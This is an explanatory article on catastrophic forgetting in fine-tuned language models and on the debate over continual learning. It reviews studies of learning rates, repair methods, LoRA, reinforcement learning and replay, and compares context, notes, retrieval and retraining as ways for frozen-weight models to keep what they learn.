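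Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape. A sharper model is closer to instability at a given fine-tuning learning rate, so it tends to overwrite its existing features instead of making small adjustments to them. On this account, longer pretraining does harm because of the falling learning rate that comes with it. Rofin and colleagues reproduced part of the pattern in a toy network with 100 coordinates, where large steps erased features that the new task did not need and small steps mostly preserved them.

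Nobody has proved that language models follow the 2/η rule. The standard theory describes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models on random batches with methods that adjust the step for each weight. The evidence on learning rates during fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of overtraining, although the fine-tuning evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

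### Why the measurements disagree

Two studies of the same model and data can report different amounts of forgetting just because they used different learning rates. Studies also often differ in how long the new training lasts. The s1.1 and LIMO reasoning models, which trained for a few passes over small datasets, forgot little, as expected from Kalajdzievski's finding about training steps. Forgetting can also happen within a single run. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models lost the ability to solve problems they had solved earlier in the same fine-tuning.

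Forgetting also depends on how similar the tasks are and how many there are. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 7 or 8 billion weights on general instructions, then on school maths problems and finally on competition maths. They compared plain sequential training with several forms of replay. Averaged over MMLU and two maths tests, the models' final scores were 48.5, 52.5 and 52.1 after plain training, against 50.8, 54.4 and 54.5 with the best replay method. The gap of about two points suggests that plain training did little more damage than replay over three related tasks. It does not measure the total loss, because the models may also have lost some ability when trained with replay.

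In a sequence of 11 tasks, the gaps were larger and less even. One model scored 52.0% on the school maths problems after plain training and 63.8% with a fixed amount of replay. On a science quiz, plain training did slightly better, with 95.2% against 94.4%. A study's conclusion about whether replay is needed could therefore depend on which of these tasks it tested.

Results also depend on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. Harmon and colleagues noticed that a model specialised in code might answer a question about US presidents and then add a block of code, often with the answer inside it. Their scoring could miss such an answer. The apparent forgetting shrank a great deal when they gave the models a few worked examples in the expected format. Some reasoning models trained on code replied with a number when the test required a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4%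 of the questions, and a major cause was that it ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. To reduce this problem, the 2026 version of the study also used a language model to judge the answers.

These cases are real failures for a user, but they are different from losing the knowledge itself, as Harmon and colleagues point out. Their measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, so their figures are better read as losses of performance than of knowledge.

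All this evidence comes from models whose weights are publicly available. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports large losses in ten closed commercial models after fine-tuning on maths and then on medical questions, but its figures are not usable evidence about how much the leading commercial models forget. The paper never explains how the models were fine-tuned without access to their weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the paper does not mention using one, and for the closed models it describes only an analysis of their outputs. It also describes the learning rate as both constant and decaying.

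## Whether a forgotten skill is erased, and what preserves it

Fine-tuning may erase a skill or only stop the model from using it. If networks had to erase old skills to make room for new ones, forgetting would reflect a limit on how much they can hold. If the old skills survive unused, or if a different training procedure would have kept them, forgetting is a problem with the training.

### Evidence that skills survive fine-tuning

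Fine-tuned models sometimes regain a lost ability when a user words the request differently. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported this in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023) and linked it to task inference, the process by which a model implicitly identifies the task a prompt calls for. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical questions might treat an arithmetic problem as a medical question, and a prompt that looks less like its recent training data could avoid the mistake.

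Researchers can also look for a skill inside the network. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random labels to make them forget a skill, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the right answers from the models' internal features. The probe worked about as well as it had before the forgetting. This shows that the information was still there, but not that the model could use it, because the probe learned from its own labelled examples.

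A skill may also survive for a while and then disappear. Luo (not the Luo who led the 2023 study), Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), using small models trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar can expand into any of six pairs of simpler symbols, which are interchangeable, like synonyms. Four rounds of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. After pretraining the models on the full grammar, the researchers fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

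The deleted pairs' share of the models' output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when a deleted pair appeared in the input, the models' internal features were still almost the same as for its synonyms, and the models still predicted what followed almost as well as possible. The features and predictions deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

The explanation depends on Adam, a widely used optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however small the gradient. After t steps in the same direction, a weight has moved about ηt, but steps in random directions largely cancel and move it only about η√t. The new data suppresses the skill by pushing weights steadily in one direction, so suppression takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Luo and colleagues attribute the later erasure to accumulated random steps, so it should take a number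 proportional to 1/η². Runs at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, matched both predictions. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would therefore take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many.

An eight-layer model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, showed the same order of events. French almost vanished from its output well before the 100th step, but its internal processing of French remained largely intact until about then. Training on French text again before that point restored the language immediately, while after it the model relearned French much less readily. Two coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights showed a similar gap only in some cases, so the evidence for larger models is limited.

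### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tried to restore lost skills by undoing some of the changes from fine-tuning. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split each resulting matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. They assume that the new skill is contained in a few strong patterns, and that the randomness of training produces many weak ones that damage other skills. For a square matrix, the method deletes every pattern weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0.8, it would keep only the first two patterns.

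They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks, and gave each of the 14 resulting models nine unrelated tests. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and raised it by at least 3 in 55. On average, the repair undid 80.9% of the damage while keeping 73.1% of the incidental gains and 97.3% of the accuracy on the new task.

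In the worst case, fine-tuning on medical questions cut a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that drop, which puts the score at about 82%. Fine-tuning also made some models refuse fewer harmful requests, although the training data had nothing to do with safety. One model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 81%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%.

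This is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, because the method has access to the original weights. Restoring those weights entirely would bring back every lost skill without showing what the fine-tuned model still held. Even a weighted average of the old and new weights undid 76.3% of the damage, though it kept only 55.8% of the incidental gains. The result does show that one set of weights can hold most of the old skills along with the new one, so the model did not have to lose its arithmetic to learn medicine.

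Tang and colleagues' method, HyperRepair, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a side network with about 0.13% as many weights as the model. The side network takes the model's internal features as input and corrects the last of them before the model produces a token. A gate adjusts the amount of correction according to the prompt, to keep the specialist skill intact. The researchers trained side networks for nine fine-tuned models, then trained another network to generate one for a model outside its training set, using a record of how fine-tuning had shifted that model's features on 150 general prompts.

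After repair, six unseen models of 7 or 8 billion weights reached 93.4% of the original models' average on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their specialist scores. Going by the published scores, they were at about 82% of the original average before the repair, so the repair closed roughly three-fifths of the gap.

Some of that gain was new learning, since the side networks trained on labelled examples of general tasks. One repaired model scored 70.4 on a test where the original had scored 51.4. New learning is less likely to explain the recovery of a model fine-tuned to classify legal text. Its score on competition maths fell from 39.3 to 3.6 and returned to 39.4 after repair, and a side network of under 10 million weights could hardly have learned that much maths by itself. This recovery is better evidence of suppression than the spectral method provides, because the repaired model still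 runs on its fine-tuned weights.

### Damage that later editing does not undo

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that they could prevent the damage caused by continued pretraining but could hardly repair it. They trained existing models further on new text, mainly Korean, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting other text, such as English and code. To find the cause, they repeated the training, each time keeping one group of weights fixed at its old values.

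Much of the forgetting came from changes to the output embeddings, the weights a model uses to score each token as a possible next token. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, keeping the part of these embeddings that received the smallest gradients constant prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well.

The affected embeddings belong to tokens that the new text rarely contains. At each position in the text, the gradient for the embedding w_t of token t is

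∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

where p_t is the probability the model gives to t, h is its features for the context, and 1[t = y] equals 1 if t is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. An English word that never appears in the Korean text only ever receives p_t h, a tiny push towards a lower score. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, so a tiny but consistent push becomes an almost full-sized step. For a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ the step is 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, of full size. With ε at 10⁻⁴ it is 0.05%.

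Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 0.4 to 12 billion weights. It didn't reduce learning in most runs, though two of six runs of one small model learned less Korean. Editing the embeddings after training worked far worse. When Han and colleagues subtracted the drift shared by the embeddings of absent tokens, they recovered at most 4.6% of the loss. They think the other changes to the embeddings had come to compensate for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes with nothing to offset.

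The contrast with *Spectral Unforgetting* is probably due to the data. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned on English question sets, which share most of their vocabulary with the tests. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on English instructions, fixing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting, while fixing some inner layers removed 28% and 40%. Their edits also changed only the output embeddings, whereas the spectral method filters each weight matrix it repairs.

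The failure of editing also doesn't prove that the models had lost their English. Damage to output embeddings affects the last step, where the model turns features into words. A model could retain its English but give English words scores that are too low.

### Smaller steps

Low learning rates help by rotating features less, and the estimate that erasure takes 1/η² steps gives another reason. At a tenth of the rate, the model needs about 10 times as many steps to learn the same amount, but its random drift over those steps is about 32% (√10/10) of the drift at the original rate.

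In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

Lowering the learning rate without training for longer makes a model learn less of the new skill. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught models facts about 200 fictional authors. After standard fine-tuning, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 53.5% to 83.5% on questions about these facts, but lost an average of 9.6 points on four general tests. With a small learning rate, it lost only 1.5 points on the general tests but reached 65.8% on the new facts.

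Their own method, FINCH, changes the learning rate η during training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the forgetting caused by one step is at most roughly proportional to η√L, where L is the current loss on the new data. FINCH keeps that product constant by setting η proportional to 1/√L. A loss of 4 gives half the rate of a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the rate, up to a cap. The learning rate is therefore highest late in training, when the model already fits the new data fairly well.

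FINCH reached 83.3% on the new facts and raised the general scores by 0.1 points. On a model with 8 billion weights, it reached 84.3% and lowered the general scores by 1.2 points, while standard fine-tuning reached 83.3% and lowered them by 9.0. Across three kinds of task and both models, FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% on average. The proof gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that this schedule is the best one.

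### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but LoRA of rank 16 trains only about 131,000 (2 × 4,096 × 16). One might therefore expect it to disturb existing skills less than full fine-tuning does.

LoRA often preserves earlier skills better than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared scores on earlier abilities after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code. LoRA scored 0.617 and full fine-tuning scored 0.545. After continued pretraining on maths, the scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found less forgetting with LoRA, even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but LoRA forgot more with some choices of learning rate and scaling factor.

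The amount of new learning lost with LoRA also varies. In Prashant and colleagues' test on the smaller model, LoRA lowered the score on the new facts by 1.2 points and reduced the average loss on general tests from 9.6 points to 7.4. When Han and colleagues taught Korean to a model with 0.5 billion weights, LoRA reduced new learning by 27.1% and forgetting by only 12.0%. Most of that protection came from freezing the output embeddings, which LoRA does by default. When they were allowed to change, forgetting rose 23-fold. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

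LoRA has been tested on a longer sequence of tasks than the other methods here. Lu and colleagues used it throughout their 11-task sequence and tested models with up to 9 billion weights. Replay still helped on some tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. The experiments trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. When both methods were equally accurate on the new task, reinforcement learning had left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged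 them substantially.

An example with a single question shows why. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 75% and B to 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of B alone raises B to 100%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), measures how far the new probabilities q are from the old probabilities p. It is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, after reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, after supervised fine-tuning.

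In small networks that sorted images, this measure, taken on the new task alone, accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version with p and q exchanged accounted for 96%. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%, even when the researchers weighted each change by its Fisher information, as EWC does. In the language models the relationship was weaker, at 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning has any advantage beyond staying close to the original model. The image networks could label an even number with any even digit and an odd number with any odd digit, so many sets of labels were correct. Networks trained with supervision on the correct labels nearest to their existing answers forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning, so the benefit evidently comes from the answers the network trains on.

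Reinforcement learning was no less accurate on the new tasks in these tests, but it takes more computation and needs answers that a program can check. It also learns from what the model already produces at least occasionally, so it would be a poor way to teach the names of 200 fictional authors, which the model has almost no chance of guessing.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method of *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), keeps to the model's own answers without needing a reward. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question x together with a demonstration answer y. The model in training, π_θ, sees only the question, and learns to answer as the teacher π does. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), which applies the idea to small models, gives the loss as

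E[log π_θ(y′ | x) − log π(y′ | prompt containing x and y)]

where y′ is an answer sampled from the model in training. An answer to which that model gives a probability of 0.2 and the teacher only 0.05 adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the loss, so training makes it rarer. The method in effect moves a skill from in-context learning into the weights. The answers keep the meaning of the demonstration but stay in the model's usual style, which should limit the KL divergence.

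Sampling answers throughout training takes extra computation. Prashant and colleagues add that methods that use a teacher to score a model's own samples work poorly when the original model rarely produces the necessary answers. New facts may therefore also be hard to teach with SDFT.

### Replay of the model's own text

Classic replay requires old data, and most developers do not publish their pretraining text, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sample text from it, and add a penalty to the training loss for the KL divergence between the frozen and fine-tuned models' predictions on that text.

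A model with 2 million weights learned four small tasks in a row: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training it completely lost each task as it learned later ones, but with self-generated replay it lost none of them.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article or a program. Replaying this text with the KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of general knowledge. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the penalty. When the model instead trained to predict that text without the penalty, it forgot more than with no replay.

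Even a little real data reduces forgetting. When Han and colleagues mixed 1% of old text into the Korean training, forgetting fell by 28% in a model with 0.5 billion weights and by 38% in one with about a billion. Adding the higher ε brought the reductions to 80% and 74%.

The table gives the largest tests of each method in these studies. A sequence of one means the researchers fine-tuned on a single new task or body of text.

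| Method | Cost in new learning | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | More steps, or a weaker new skill | 8 billion | 1 |
| Loss-dependent learning rate | Little or none | 8 billion | 1 |
| Higher ε for output embeddings | None in most runs | 12 billion | 1 |
| LoRA | From about a point of accuracy to a quarter of the new learning | 9 billion | 11 |
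| Reinforcement learning | None at equal accuracy, but needs checkable answers | 7 billion | 1 |
| Replay of self-generated text | Small if the model has spare capacity | 1 billion | 4, with 2 million weights |

According to Abro and Tahir, Kimi-K2.6, an open model, has about a trillion weights, more than 80 times as many as the largest model in the table. The experiments here also did not test whether any of these methods would preserve skills through hundreds of successive tasks.

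### When a model has no room left

Replay failed in one situation, when a model had been pretrained on a lot of text for its size. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. No matter how strongly they penalised changes to its English, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. A similar model with 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English.

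They attribute this to limited storage capacity, which is also one explanation of catastrophic overtraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. When a model has already filled this space, forgetting does show a limit on what the network can hold, and no training method can remove that limit.

Small commercial models may come close to that limit, because developers sometimes pretrain them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to get a model that is cheap to run. But a model with a trillion weights would need 17 quadrillion tokens to reach 17,000 per weight, more than 5,000 times the 3 trillion that Springer and colleagues' longer-trained model was trained on.

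## Whether a model with fixed weights can accumulate skills

The methods in the previous section matter only when someone trains a model further. Developers do that in large stages before a release and then stop. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that a frontier model's weights stay frozen once people are using it. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, the weights do not change.

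In the 2010s, Kirkpatrick and colleagues worried that a network would lose old skills as it learned new ones. The current form of the worry is that a released model, whose weights are fixed, learns nothing lasting and so cannot get better at a job by doing it.

Forgetting is one reason to keep the weights frozen. According to Transformer, enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make a model lose its initial training, and hostile users could easily teach it to be racist. Frozen weights also make a model more predictable. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview with the company that people trust a system with static weights because it should work today if it worked yesterday, whereas a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Curing forgetting completely would not remove the risk from hostile users or the need for consistent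 behaviour.

### Learning on the job

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He could reword a model's instructions, but he could not give it feedback and watch it improve over months. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong.

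Patel found that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. After seeing his versions, the model began to make good suggestions. This is in-context learning, and what the model had learned about his style disappeared when the session ended.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate such work within five years even if progress stalled, because they could easily collect data on each task. Bricken's argument applies joint training to jobs. This works for skills that many workplaces share, but no dataset contains Patel's preferences about his own podcast until someone has worked with him for a while.

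Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level ability to take another 5 to 10 years. Unlike Etzioni in 2016, he was not reassured that AI systems lacked this ability, because he thought their value would jump once they had it.

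Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the emphasis on continual learning was correct. His reasoning starts from the term "artificial general intelligence", which he thinks researchers adopted in reaction to narrow programs that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess and do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to supply that generality, because more of it made a model better at almost everything.

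Sutskever said that by that standard, a human is not a general intelligence either, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence as a very able 15-year-old who knows little and then learns programming or medicine. A network like Gato, with its 604 tasks, would meet the old standard of breadth much better than this standard of learning ability.

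Sutskever attributes the gap to poor generalisation. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100, and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student. This is closer to the complaint Marcus made in 2018 than to the forgetting that elastic weight consolidation addresses, because the first student has forgotten nothing, but the practice does not carry over to other work.

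### Sutton's cure and the loss of plasticity

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem lies in the design of language models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Patel summarised Sutton's position as being that language models will not learn on the job however large they become, so AI needs a new architecture, which would remove the need for a separate training phase.

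Sutton has proposed an architecture called OaK. According to *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Canadian research institute Amii, all of its components learn continually, and the system learns a separate step size for each weight. A weight whose step size falls almost to zero barely changes. This resembles the stiff springs of elastic weight consolidation, except that the system learns the stiffness from experience.

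Separate step sizes would not be enough on their own. In the two-weight model of the first section, B's error has no slope along w2, so training on B alone leaves w2 unchanged whatever its step size. It therefore cannot reach the weights that solve both tasks without some information about A, such as a stored example.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton makes the stronger claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

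Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues presented continual backpropagation in *Nature* in 2024 as a remedy for a different problem, loss of plasticity. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, explains in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that loss of plasticity works in the opposite direction to forgetting, because earlier learning makes later learning harder.

One cause involves a common type of unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training can move the unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every example. The unit then always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged and the unit stays inactive. A network that accumulates many such units over a long series of tasks has fewer working units left to learn with.

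Continual backpropagation trains a network in the usual way but also keeps replacing a few of its least useful units. It judges usefulness by how active a unit has recently been and how large its weights to the next layer are. Each new unit starts with random input weights and output weights of zero, so adding it does not change what the network currently does. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful. In the 2024 experiments, networks under standard training became steadily worse at learning new tasks, eventually doing no better than a shallow network, while networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn.

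These results do not establish Sutton's claim about forgetting. Suppose a network plays Pong for a month and then Breakout for a month. Units that respond only to Pong are inactive throughout the second month, so the algorithm would rate them as useless and might replace them, which would speed up forgetting. Protecting them would require a measure of usefulness that covers more than recent activity. Sutton may have such a measure in mind, but continual backpropagation as published does not include one.

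He may also accept some forgetting as the right behaviour. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so the agent has to keep revising its approximations. Such an agent needs to retain only what remains useful to it, which is easier than maintaining full performance on ten Atari games.

Loss of plasticity also seems milder in language models than in the networks that first showed it. Lampinen notes that two standard features of their training reduce it: layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. He adds that if language models lost much of their ability to learn during pretraining, the later stages of their training would not work.

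### The case for keeping the weights fixed

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel has set the wrong goal. In his view, language models do not need to learn as people do, just as airliners did not need to copy birds. He expects systems built on language models to learn continually in their own way as developers give them more computation and context.

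In the comments on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, a reply that is evidently his makes the technical claim that developers do not have to update the weights, because the models can learn in context. Another reply concedes that this goes somewhat against the "bitter lesson", Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat hand-built additions. A memory system added to a language model looks like such an addition. The reply defends it as practical and asks whether Patel's better design matters if it is 20 years away.

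Lambert's claim is about behaviour, so it depends on whether the system does its hundredth job better than its first, not on where the information is stored. One of his readers denied that current assistants improve in this way, claiming that after a month of daily discussions about a deep subject, a model would recall some of the conversations but perform no better than a fresh copy. The reader gave no measurements. Patel's experience with essays suggests that recalled material helps when it contains worked corrections, as his rewritten paragraphs did.

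Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more than Patel allowed, though he agreed that learning on the job is very useful and also put the start of dramatic change at around 2032. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same using comments from colleagues and its own judgement of the results. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered both to be differences of degree, and both were shrinking.

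Sutskever identifies a similar weakness but regards it as more fundamental. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, because the teenager can already sense how well it is going. He calls this sense a value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of future reward. People also learn quickly in fields such as mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, and he thinks this suggests that they simply have a better learning method. If models became better at judging their own work, that would close the gap Greenblatt describes, but it might not if Sutskever is right, because he says anything a value function achieves is possible without one, only more slowly.

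Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job was the main limit in 2025. He thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody offered it as an easy product. On most other useful work, he thought, models fell short because they were poor agents or got confused. Lampinen makes the related point that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still reach new results in it.

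Anthropic's leaders were the most optimistic about a direct solution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had "some evidence" that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both may know of unpublished results, but their company also benefits from such expectations.

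### What the substitutes retain

Systems with fixed weights currently rely on four substitutes for a solution. Three change the model's input, and the fourth, retraining, changes the model itself.

A long context is the simplest way for a model with fixed weights to accumulate skills. At each step the model receives the exact words of everything in the session so far, so it can use an instruction or a correction from hours earlier. It can also learn a pattern from the context, as with Patel's rewritten paragraphs. According to Transformer, several companies offer windows of 1 to 2 million tokens. If a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, 2 million tokens would hold 50 days of work, while three years on a job would need about 44 million.

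Models also use some parts of the window better than others. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes a software engineer's experiments in which Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 became less consistent as the input grew, well before it reached the stated limit. In one experiment, the model was more likely to miss information in the middle of a long input or confuse it with other parts. The context is lost when the session ends, which the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

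Written notes carry some of a session's content forward. In a process called compaction, the system asks the model for a summary when a session approaches its context limit, then discards the full record and continues from the summary. Assistants with a memory feature do something similar across sessions by storing facts, such as a user's preferred writing style, and inserting them into the next conversation. To reduce a session of 200,000 tokens to a summary of 2,000, the model has to choose what to keep without knowing what the later work will be.

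A summary can omit something the model needs later. Patel and the coding agent Claude Code would work out an optimisation together, and after compaction the agent would often reverse it because the summary left out the reason for it. Notes can also have too much influence. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note in conversations where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note. The same piece predicts that notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as newer models use them better.

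Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) repeated the saxophone comparison and added that even an infinite line of students could not write notes that would let the next one play well on the first try. The comparison is strongest for skills the model does not have. Patel's students are beginners, whereas a model that reads notes about a company's software can already program and needs only the facts about that company. Patel allows for something like this when he expects summaries to be brittle mainly in fields other than software engineering, since so much of the work in software engineering is text.

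Retrieval gets round the size limit by keeping documents outside the model. The system searches them for the passages that best match the user's request and puts those into the context, and the model answers from them. The store can grow almost without limit and keeps every document exactly, but the model receives only what the search finds. Suppose a company stores 10,000 customer complaints and the system retrieves five for each new case. If complaints about one supplier have slowly become more frequent over two years, no set of five will show the trend, though an experienced employee might have noticed it.

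Periodic retraining is the only one of the four that changes the weights. The developer collects new material, trains the model on it and releases a new version. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic gathering successful Claude Code sessions every month and adding them to the supervised training of its next model. The author thinks this could produce very powerful coding agents but would not amount to continual learning. The model learns weeks later from what its users do in general, and it can lose some older skills in each round, as it does in post-training.

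More frequent training rounds would narrow the difference. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, weekly fine-tuning runs become daily and include more and more on-the-job data, according to a comment on Patel's 2025 post, evidently by a co-author of the scenario. The commenter gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because automated programming should speed up the research.

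Retraining a separate model for each user is also expensive because users can no longer share the work of reading the weights from memory. The hardware has to read them at every step, and one reading can serve all the conversations it is processing together. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 conversations at once. A large company with its own version of the weights could generate that much traffic, but serving a single user might be a hundred times less efficient. Low-rank adaptation reduces the problem because many users can share the frozen weights, but Transformer's writer doubts that the small additions can carry large new skills.

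| Substitute | Where the new information goes | What it keeps | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model's input | Exact words, and patterns the model can follow from them | Everything, when the session ends |
| Written notes | Text loaded into later sessions | Facts, preferences and instructions | Unrecorded reasons, and skills that are hard to describe |
| Retrieval | A searchable store | Whole documents in almost any number | Patterns spread over more documents than the search returns |
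| Periodic retraining | The weights | Skills and general patterns | Details of one user's work, and some older skills |

Developers can combine these methods. For example, a system might write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train their content into its weights by self-distillation. Lampinen thinks such a combination could be sufficient, and that expense and technical difficulty are often bigger obstacles than flaws in the methods. He still considers cumulative learning the weakest point of current language models. They can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into other contexts, and even after learning huge numbers of tasks, they do not learn an entirely new field as quickly as one might hope.

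### Networks that change part of themselves

Lampinen also raises the possibility that the sharp boundary between context and weights is the mistake. In the brain, connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no clear line between short-term and long-term learning. Google Research has published two designs that move in this direction.

Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module to a larger network. While the system is in use, the large network stays frozen and the module updates its own weights whenever it predicts something badly. For example, a module with one weight m, which starts at 0, might predict m times its input. If it receives an input of 1 paired with the value 2, its error is 2, and if each update corrects half the error, m becomes 1. The next time the pair appears, the error is only 1 and m becomes 1.5. Repeated pairs change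 the module less and less, so its larger updates come mostly from new ones.

A trainable module added to a frozen network stores information in its weights, so the information takes up no space in the context. But the module learns from data in the order they arrive, so new items could disturb old ones, as in any sequential training. Freezing the network protects the skills it learned in pretraining, while what the system learns after release has less protection.

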